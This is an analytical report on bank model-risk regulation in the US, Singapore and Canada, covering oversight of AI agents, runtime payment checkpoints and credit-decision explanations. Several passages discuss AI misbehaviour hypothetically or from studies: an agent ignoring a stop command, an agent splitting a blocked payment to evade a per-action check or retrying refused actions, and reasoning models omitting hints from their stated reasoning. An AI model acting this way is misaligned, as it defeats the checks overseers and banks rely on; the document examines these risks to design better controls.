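Because defaults are correlated, a large gap between predicted and actual defaults is weaker evidence of a bad model, but it is still a reason for a review. If the bank wanted a forecast for this particular year and signs of a downturn were already visible, missing them is a fault in the model. One bad year proves little if the bank wanted a long-run average. Reviewers can check whether other lenders had a similar year, and whether the extra defaults are spread across the portfolio or come mostly from one industry, such as restaurants. They can also look at several years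 together, since a recession can't explain predictions that are 30% too low in both good years and bad.

The test is also slow, because a one-year forecast takes a year to check. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve advised banks to add early-warning measures, such as trends soon after a model's introduction, but not to use them in place of the full comparison. For this portfolio, an obvious early-warning measure would be missed payments in the first three months.

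### Models whose code the bank cannot see

Many banks buy their models, and vendors often keep the code and data secret. Under SR 11-7, a bank was to require the vendor to provide evidence of how it had developed the product, test results, and a clear statement of where the model might fail. The bank then had to validate its own use of the model. Without the code, it could rely more on sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see how the outputs respond, and on benchmarking against other models or data.

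For example, the bank could feed a vendor's credit model 500 pairs of applications that are identical except for $1,000 of annual income. The estimated probability of default should barely differ within each pair. If it jumps from 2% to 9% for some pairs, the bank has found an instability without seeing the vendor's code. The bank can also run its old scorecard alongside the new product and, after a year, compare both sets of predictions with the actual defaults on its loans. These tests can still miss a fault that appears only with inputs nobody tried, and the vendor's next update may introduce another.

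In SR 26-2 the agencies acknowledge that a bank may not get the code, data or methodology for a vendor's model that it would have for its own. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance, to monitor it, and to compare its output with real outcomes. A bank that customises the product should document and justify the changes. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this a lighter touch and notes that the agencies no longer explicitly ask for a contingency plan in case the vendor's model becomes unavailable.

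The older text put more pressure on vendors, because a bank that took it seriously had to ask them for evidence. Separate guidance on outside suppliers may restore some of that pressure. The agencies have proposed a new version, and in November they extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The new version will also be non-binding.

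### How much force the guidance has

The two texts mostly agree on good practice. They differ more in whom they cover, how specific they are, and what happens to a bank that doesn't follow them.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with significant model risk |
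| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Board of directors | The board or its delegates approve the policies and review them annually | No specific duties |
| Departing from the guidance | Unclear, because the text refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Some of this loosening had already come in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin.

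The change in the fourth row matters most for demand. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but banks had reason to treat it as more than advice. Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review its status. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concludes that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had not sent it. The Fed replied that such letters were not binding, but GAO held that this didn't matter because the Act also covers guidance and SR 11-7 had a substantial impact on how banks run themselves.

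The GAO decided whether Congress was entitled to review SR 11-7, and left open what an examiner could do to a bank that ignored the guidance. The American Banker column therefore overstates the decision in taking it to mean that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectation regardless of its label. The GAO's finding about impact still matters, because it means that a text with no legal force could lead banks to change their internal operations.

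The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, is worded more carefully than SR 11-7. It almost never uses "should", which appears throughout SR 11-7, and usually states instead that "sound practice involves" doing something. It also states that non-compliance won't result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, stating that non-compliance "alone" won't. A footnote in SR 26-2 keeps the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

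If the bank with 260 defaults never compares them with the forecast and keeps setting aside money for 200, an examiner can't criticise it merely for skipping the outcomes analysis that SR 26-2 describes. The examiner can still argue that holding too little money against losses is unsafe, but making that case takes more work and may happen only after the losses are visible. Banks therefore have more room to save on validation than they had in 2025.

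Some politicians want to reverse the wider trend. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has cited AI risks in urging regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to issue criticism to banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In footnote 3, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they considered these models "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that banks' own risk management should guide the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. Sullivan & Cromwell therefore read the footnote as leaving such AI under the general expectations that apply to everything a bank does.

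The guidance has an odd scope. It covers the default model in the example but not an agent that reads the model's estimate and releases a loan. It also would not cover a language model that replaced the default model and predicted the same 2%, although the bank could check it against the same 260 defaults in the same way.

It is debatable how much AI coverage the exclusion removed. An agent that drafts a contract doesn't produce a quantitative estimate, so it never fitted the 2011 definition of a model well. But supervisors often judged banks' AI under that framework, according to Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Nichols says the old guidance created uncertainty that held back innovation, and welcomes the exclusion as helping banks pursue "responsible innovation".

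American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) gives a more technical argument for the exclusion. Validators can study a credit model before its release because its inputs and method are fixed. Vendors update generative models continuously, and employees find unplanned uses for them, so full validation before deployment is nearly impossible, according to the column. It adds that delay is also risky, because Anthropic's Mythos model can find software vulnerabilities at machine speed and attackers with similar tools won't wait for a bank to finish validating its defences. It also argues that, despite the footnote, banks still have to know where an AI tool's output goes and who is responsible for it.

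The earlier American Banker column accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work on one process, each uses the previous one's output as its input, so a mistake can spread before the owner of any single agent notices. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

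The critics have the better case on agents. No bank can test every situation that an agent or a credit model will meet, and SR 11-7 dealt with this for credit models by requiring limits on use and monitoring afterwards. A bank can also ask a vendor to hold a version fixed while it runs its tests. The difficulty of complete validation is a better reason to write different guidance for agents than to have none.

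In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming. That same month Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was asking which parts of model risk management should apply to AI at all. More than seven months after the OCC's announcement, the request does not appear to have come out. The agencies had already put similar questions to the industry in 2021, in the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The OCC has partly filled the gap for its own examiners with the November framework, which it intends mainly for generative and agentic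 systems.

Banks have financial reasons to be careful in the meantime. The earlier American Banker column reports that since January insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and that vendors cap their liability at twelve months of fees. If both apply, a bank whose agent makes an expensive mistake could bear most of the loss itself.

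### Good estimates and obedient systems

Even at its strictest, this guidance did not require a model to accept commands, and it did not need to. A credit model only produces a number, so an officer who disagrees can ignore the number, and a bank can stop using the model if it wants to.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to override a high-risk system. SR 11-7 assumed that bank staff could already override models and had banks count the overrides, mainly as evidence about accuracy. If officers overrule a model often, or if their decisions regularly turn out better than its predictions, the model probably needs rebuilding.

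An agent could therefore do well on all three parts of validation and still keep working for ten minutes after an officer told it to stop. The guidance rewards predictability, which is closer to coherence than to steerability. It also puts more direct pressure on the model than Article 14 does. A vendor can often meet Article 14 with software around the model, but validators can reject a model they find predicts badly or send it back for redevelopment.

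Predictability does help the people in charge, who can set sensible limits only if they know roughly what a system will do. Validation methods could also measure steerability if supervisors asked for it. A bank might give an agent 300 stop commands in the middle of realistic tasks. If the agent obeyed every one, and the tests were independent, the bank could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. But the tests could have the same problem as the loans. If they resemble each other, they could all miss the same failure, and the bank would have much less evidence than 300 independent tests would provide.

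## How bank supervisors in the US and Singapore treat AI agents

SR 26-2, the US model guidance of April 2026, leaves out AI agents, but US bank examiners still ask about AI, and in November the OCC gave them a framework for doing so. Singapore's central bank has gone further. In July 2026 it published a design for checking each action an agent proposes before it takes effect, and in October it issued guidelines that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI.

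### What US examiners ask

By the start of July, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine bank examination. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank places on its models' behaviour, how it organises human review, and whether it has a kill switch. They also ask which staff can step in when a system fails, and whether AI tools use data without authorisation. They expect a written backup plan.

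Examiners also ask whether a bank holds its AI vendors, and those vendors' subcontractors, to standards comparable to its own. They ask how the bank would separate itself from a vendor whose system has been compromised, which is close to asking for the contingency plan that supervisors had just stopped asking for in SR 26-2.

The agencies have not required any particular practice, and they treat the questions mainly as fact-finding. But few banks would want to tell their supervisor in writing that they can't switch off an agent that approves loans. The cheapest way to avoid that answer is to let staff revoke the agent's passwords, which works whether or not the agent would stop when told to. The question therefore creates demand for a way to shut agents off, but not necessarily for agents that follow instructions.

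Meanwhile, banks are giving agents more autonomy. Tolomia reports that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents later in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced the framework on 4 November. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. The framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars. The last column below applies the pillars to the hypothetical bank's loan agent.

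| Pillar | Components | Possible use with the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The bank writes down whether the agent may release money or only prepare the file |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The bank estimates the cost of a wrongly released loan and its chance of recovering the money |
| Control | Human controls (in or on the loop); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; governance of data; management of model risk | An officer approves each release, and the agent can't open other customers' files |
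| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named executive answers for the agent and receives reports of its errors |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff can suspend the agent and finish its open files by hand |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Auditors check that the approval step still works after a vendor's update |

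Under the framework, a bank may classify an AI system by the potential consequences of its use, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much deciding and acting the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

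For example, if one of the simple agent's rules matches invoices to the wrong suppliers, the agent could send money to the wrong accounts all night. The drafting tool might make a worse mistake in a memo, but an employee reads the memo before anyone acts on it. SR 26-2 would normally cover neither system.

Under this classification, a bank can reduce an agent's risk inexpensively by limiting its authority. If the agent can no longer send money and only prepares payments for an officer to release, its risk is closer to that of the drafting tool, even though the model is unchanged. Morrison Foerster list other factors that a bank could consider, including reversibility, data sensitivity, explainability and the scope of the agent's permissions. They do not list how reliably the agent follows instructions, so a more steerable model might not receive a lower risk class.

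The amount of human involvement may depend on an agent's autonomy, the consequences of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and how many it takes. Suppose one agent freezes 50,000 suspicious bank cards a day. Spending two minutes reviewing each case would require more than 200 full-time staff. Customers can usually get a wrongly frozen card working again. Another agent sends 40 large wire transfers a day, and the bank may never recover one that goes to a thief. Reviewing each wire for five minutes would take less than three and a half hours a day. It would be sensible for staff to approve every wire beforehand and only monitor the card freezes. Small instant payments are harder to oversee because they are both numerous and difficult to reverse.

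For more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may also test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and recover. The framework extends to outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as a customer's AI assistant logging in to pay bills. The bank can't retrain these agents, so it can only use external controls.

The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks and mostly suggests what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework will influence banks through examiners. A compliance officer who knows which sixteen subjects an examiner might raise will probably prepare for them, but has little reason to spend heavily on those where a short written answer would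 be enough. The OCC also plans to update the framework regularly, so it is a poor specification for a provider that needs a year to change how it trains a model.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, also supervises its banks, insurers and other financial firms. It issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a public consultation that began in November 2025. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), including generative AI and AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

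The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) describes the contents of its guidelines as supervisory expectations, while the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency says its framework does not create any. MAS does not fine an institution just for falling short of its guidelines, but it can take the shortfall into account when assessing the institution's risk.

Institutions should meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight by the board and senior management, and on systems for managing AI risk, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on having enough capable staff.

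Human oversight probably belongs to the later phase. When MAS announced the draft in November 2025, it listed human oversight among the life-cycle controls, along with third-party risks, testing, monitoring and explainability, according to the copy on Mondo Visione. If the final text keeps that arrangement, a bank that deploys an agent today has almost two years to meet MAS's expectations for human oversight. In the draft, MAS also asked institutions to apply each control in proportion to the assessed risk, so a low-risk tool might need very little oversight.

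In the draft, that assessment had three dimensions, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*. Impact is the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it. Complexity comes from the technology, its novelty or the data. Reliance depends on the degree of human involvement or oversight in the process. Impact and reliance resemble the OCC's criteria. Complexity is different because it gives a bank some reason to choose the agent with simpler technology when two agents can do the same things. Like the OCC's criteria, the three dimensions do not directly reward a system for accepting correction.

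According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), the guidelines make an institution accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even if a third party developed, operates or provides it. A bank is therefore still accountable for an agent's bad payment when the model belongs to a vendor. This could lead the bank to ask vendors for better evidence of how their agents behave, or it could equally lead the bank to distrust every agent and buy controls that work with any of them.

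MAS has kept the guidelines general on purpose. Asked about the risks of autonomous agents, its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said a principles-based approach lets institutions apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves, Fintech News Singapore reports. This is a reasonable way to keep rules from going out of date, but it gives vendors few specific requirements to build to. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful, and any resulting guidance could arrive before the second phase begins.

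### One payment through SAFR

MAS gives the technical detail in a separate white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that MAS developed the paper with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. JPMorgan is therefore helping to design checks on agents, and it also plans to let its own agents run for hours unattended.

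SAFR assumes that people can't review everything an agent does. The software company Akka quotes the paper as calling traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the speed and volume at which agents act. SAFR instead has software check every action before it takes effect and refer some to a person.

A hypothetical furniture importer in Singapore lets its bank's AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent proposes to pay a timber supplier's invoice for S$48,000.

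The agent first has to declare the payment. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. For this payment, the envelope would hold the amount, the receiving account, the due date, and copies of the invoice and delivery note.

The checkpoint then confirms the agent's identity against a registry before looking up the relevant rules in a controls repository. The bank fills this repository from its own policies, regulation, product rules and the customer's instructions. Suppose the importer has authorised automatic payments of up to S$50,000 to approved suppliers, and the bank requires a person's approval whenever a supplier's account details change.

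A component called the disposition engine compares the payment with these rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The amount is under the limit and the supplier is on the list, but the account number on the invoice is new, so the engine escalates the payment, meaning it holds it for a person to review. A bank officer phones the supplier on the number already on file, learns that the supplier has not changed banks, and refuses to pay the fraudulent invoice.

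If the account number had been the usual one, the engine would have let the payment execute automatically. It would have denied a payment to a sanctioned company without human review. The remaining outcome, "observe", lets an action proceed but flags it for monitoring, which might suit an ordinary payment that is twice the usual size.

Finally, an audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. The log is append-only, so staff can add entries but not change old ones, and it is designed to reveal tampering. If the real supplier complains next month about late payment, the bank can show when the agent proposed the transfer and why the engine held it. This setup is more useful than a log that an officer reads the next morning, because the engine checks the transfer while the money is still in the account.

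The bank decides how much oversight this produces in practice. If its agents propose 20,000 payments a day, the rules escalate 2% of them, and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, or four full-time staff. Escalating 10% would require 21 staff. SAFR does not fix the S$50,000 limit, so the bank can raise it to save on wages if the customer agrees. Officers who face hundreds of routine escalations may also start approving them without looking.

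A check on single actions can miss a pattern. If the engine blocks an automatic payment of S$60,000, the agent might propose two payments of S$30,000. A rule on the daily total would catch this, but someone has to think of that rule first. An agent with the right training would treat the first refusal as final.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR, which differ in where the declaration comes from. With native integration, the agent itself produces the governance record before each action. This relies more on the agent, which must declare its actions completely and honestly. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the commands that an existing agent sends to other systems. These commands show what the agent is about to do, but may give less information about why. A bank can add a gateway without help from the agent's provider, but the gateway can only stop commands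 that pass through it.

MAS reports that companies have already applied SAFR to routine payments, wealth management and preparing client material, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The published examples come mostly from companies that helped write the white paper, so they are better evidence that banks can build the system than that it catches bad payments. SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance.

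### Canada's wider definition of a model

Canada has kept AI within its model-risk rules. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies to federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. OSFI published the final text in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

Canada's E-23 counts AI and machine-learning methods as models, and defines a model by its use of input data to generate results. This is wider than the American definition, which refers to quantitative estimates. The language model inside a contract-drafting agent appears to count as a model under E-23, so the bank would have to rate its risk, review it before use and monitor it. Like the American guidance, E-23 mostly rewards systems that perform predictably. But a Canadian bank can't treat an agent as outside the rules merely because it is generative.

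### What banks have reason to buy

The four texts differ in how much they ask for and how hard they press.

| Text | Force | Applies from | What a bank has reason to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | No expectations for banks; guides examiners | November 2026 | Permission limits, approval steps for serious actions, a tested way to suspend agents |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations | October 2027 and October 2028 | An inventory of AI, human oversight, testing, evidence from vendors |
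| SAFR | Voluntary | Published July 2026 | Agent identities, checks before each action, escalation to staff, tamper-evident logs |
| Guideline E-23 | Supervisory expectations | May 2027 | Validation and monitoring |

The texts with the most force are the least specific about agents. SAFR describes exactly how to hold a payment for approval, but a bank can ignore it. The MAS guidelines are harder to ignore, but they let the bank decide what counts as adequate oversight of an agent. A supervisor could treat following SAFR as good evidence that a bank meets the guidelines. MAS has not done so, but the 2027 consultation would be an obvious time to do it.

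Vendors have already begun launching products to govern AI agents. Six weeks after MAS issued the guidelines, the Singapore company iCOMPASS launched KY-AI, which combines an AI inventory, risk assessment, approvals, testing and ongoing oversight, according to a press release in Thailand Business News, *Singapore’s iCOMPASS Launches KY-AI to Help Financial Institutions Govern Autonomous AI* (2026). Treblle, another vendor, argues that SAFR's components all depend on capturing the full content of every request and response between an agent and other software. In the United States, Fiserv launched agentOS in May, a system for running banks' agents that includes kill switches, approval steps and audit trails. PYMNTS reports that six banks helped build it and two institutions were using a test version.

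These launches suggest what vendors expect banks to want, but they are weak evidence of how much banks will pay. All three companies are selling products that wrap around the model. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes SAFR itself as a move from static oversight of models to controls at the point where a system acts. OpenAI collaborates on agentOS, so at least one leading AI developer is hearing directly what banks ask for, though it may not train its models differently as a result.

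Such controls may even weaken the demand for steerable models. If a gateway reliably blocks every forbidden payment, a bank loses less by using an agent that keeps proposing them, and may choose the agent that finishes the most invoices. The bank still loses something, because every escalated payment takes up an officer's time and every wrongly denied one annoys a customer. In the example of 20,000 payments a day, an agent that halved a 10% escalation rate by staying within its instructions would save the bank the work of about ten full-time staff.

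The logs could also make it easier for banks to buy steerable agents. A bank that ran two vendors' agents behind the same checkpoint could count how often each proposed a forbidden action, and how often it retried the action in another form after a refusal. Banks currently have few such figures to put in a contract. If they began to ask for them, a provider would have a reason to train its model to accept refusals, even though the checkpoint would stop a forbidden payment anyway.

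## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

Rules on model risk and AI agents mainly protect banks from their own mistakes, but people who are refused a loan have rights too. In the United States, they have a right to know the lender's reasons. In the European Union, they also have some protection against fully automated decisions. Both rights give lenders a reason to prefer models whose output they can break down into parts, but only the European one gives anyone power over the model's decision.

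### What an American lender has to disclose

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must either give its reasons or disclose the applicant's right to a statement of them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). It must do so within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal policy.

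Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Nor must it explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name the real factor even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

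Business borrowers have these rights too, though the rules are looser for larger firms. The hypothetical bank's loan agent would therefore have to comply, although it probably falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

Nothing in the commentary calls for a person to review the decision, and adding a reviewer can make compliance harder. If a score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the lender has to draw the reasons in the notice from both the score and the officer's assessment. The lender must then know what the officer looked at, which is harder to establish than which factors went into the score.

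### An applicant who scores 600

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 640 on a scorecard, and a woman applying for a credit card scores 600. Compared with the average applicant near the cut-off, she loses 35 points for using most of the credit on her existing cards, 25 for a late payment and 10 for a short credit history. She gains 30 for her income, which leaves her 40 points short.

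| Factor | Her points | Average near the cut-off | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 45 | 80 | −35 | 86 | −41 |
| Payment record | 85 | 110 | −25 | 112 | −27 |
| Length of history | 60 | 70 | −10 | 95 | −35 |
| Income, plus a fixed starting score | 410 | 380 | +30 | 387 | +23 |
| Total | 600 | 640 | −40 | 680 | −80 |

Lenders usually give their standard phrases numbers, called reason codes, and software picks the codes for each letter. The CFPB accepts a method that compares each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the cut-off. Her letter would then list high card use, the late payment and the short history, in that order. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants, which would move the short history ahead of the late payment.

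The order hardly matters here because all three reasons fit in the letter. Omitting the short history as too minor would be risky. With average card use, she would score 635 and still be refused. A history of average length would then raise her score to 645.

### When factors interact

A scorecard gives each factor its own points, but in many machine-learning models the effect of one factor depends on the others.

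Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with such a model. An otherwise identical applicant with low card use, no late payment and a long history would score 670. Heavy card use alone lowers the score by 15 points, a late payment lowers it by 25, and a short history alone does not change it. Heavy card use combined with a short history lowers it by another 30, perhaps because new borrowers who run up their cards often default. The woman has all three problems, so she loses 70 points and again scores 600.

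Neither factor alone accounts for those extra 30 points. A common way to divide them is the Shapley value, from game theory. It starts with the trouble-free applicant, adds the problems one at a time, and records how many points the applicant loses as each is added. It then averages each problem's loss over every possible order.

| Order of introduction | Card use | Late payment | Short history |
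|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, late payment, short history | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Card use, short history, late payment | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Late payment, card use, short history | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Late payment, short history, card use | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Short history, card use, late payment | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Short history, late payment, card use | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 25 | 15 |

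In general, if there are n problems and v(S) is the loss from a set S of them, the Shapley value of problem i is the sum of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over every set S that leaves out i. The values always add up to the total loss, which is 70 here.

The lender could just as reasonably rank the problems in other ways that also describe the model correctly. It could measure how much each problem would lower the score of an applicant with no other problems. The late payment then comes first with 25 points, card use comes second with 15, and the short history has no effect. Or it could measure how much the woman would gain by fixing one problem and keeping the rest, which puts card use first with 45 points, the short history second with 30, and the late payment last with 25.

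Defenders of the Shapley value reply that it is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as equal shares for factors with identical effects. That is true once the lender has chosen a comparison applicant, but the shares depend on that choice. If the comparison applicant also had a short history, card use would get 45 points, the late payment 25 and the short history nothing. The equal split of the extra 30 points also comes from one of the fairness conditions, not from anything the lender has discovered about why people default.

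This mostly doesn't matter with three factors, but with 300 the choice of method can determine which four the applicant is told about. The methods in the CFPB's commentary also assume that each factor has its own score, which a model with interacting factors doesn't provide. The commentary allows any other method with substantially similar results, but it is unclear what the results should be similar to.

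### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender can't use an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for a credit decision. It added in Circular 2023-03 that lenders can't tick the closest phrase on the regulation's sample form if the real reason is something else, such as where the applicant shops.

Neither is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

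The legal duty has changed much less than the withdrawal of the circulars suggests. The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons, and the commentary still requires accurate ones. A lender that can't tell from its model why it refused an applicant is breaking the same rule as before. Consumer lawyers can also still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how.

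Lenders have lost a clear warning, though, and are less afraid of enforcement as a result. The CFPB also loosened a related rule that had given them a reason to examine how their models work. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), since 21 July 2026 the regulation has expressly excluded disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its effect on a protected group. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons. But a lender that no longer expects the CFPB to look for unintended bias has less use for tools that show which factors drive its refusals.

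### Whether the reasons are true

An explanation is faithful if the factors it names drove the result. Anyone can check this for the original scorecard by adding up the points. For a complex model, the lender usually relies on a separate tool that estimates each factor's influence.

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, a research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested commercial and free explainability tools on consumer lending models. Some tools identified factors that affected the predictions, even for complex models, but no tool was best on every test, and the results depended heavily on how people used the tools. The study is old, but it is evidence against the blanket claim that machine-learning models are unexplainable. It does not show that lenders can trust the output of whichever tool they install.

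Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They point out that explanation tools can be inaccurate, or unstable enough to give different explanations for similar cases. They suggest that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. That could work in validation, where explanations are for the bank and its supervisor, but not for a rejected applicant, because better predictions across the whole loan book don't explain why the lender refused her.

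Language models raise a different problem because they can write a fluent explanation themselves, and it may omit what influenced their answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

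METR, which evaluates AI models, gave a partial answer in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It found that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed it. This helps with spotting an elaborate plan, but it helps less with credit decisions, because a model can be influenced by a postcode or a foreign-sounding name without writing anything down. A rejected applicant would want to know about those influences. Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, so their percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A lender would have to repeat the test on its own model, using details from loan files in place of the hints.

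A lender can avoid most of the difficulty by using a language model to read the payslips and bank statements and a scorecard to make the decision, because the reasons then come from the scorecard. But if the language model misreads a payslip, the reason "insufficient income" will accurately reflect the score and still be wrong about the applicant.

### The European right to an explanation and a person

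Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

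Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have given these phrases some force. The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

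The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, applicants would generally be unable to get an explanation, because the agency wouldn't owe them one and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

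The ruling therefore puts the duty on the company that produces the score, independently of its contract with the bank. The duty probably doesn't extend to every AI vendor, because SCHUFA handled the applicant's data and calculated her score itself. A company that only licenses software for a bank to run may not have the same duty.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her contradicted that assessment, showing very good credit standing. In its 2025 judgment, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the company had produced two conflicting results, it had to explain the difference.

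A company can't meet its duty to explain a credit decision by handing over a formula or a detailed account of every step, because most people couldn't follow either. Complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

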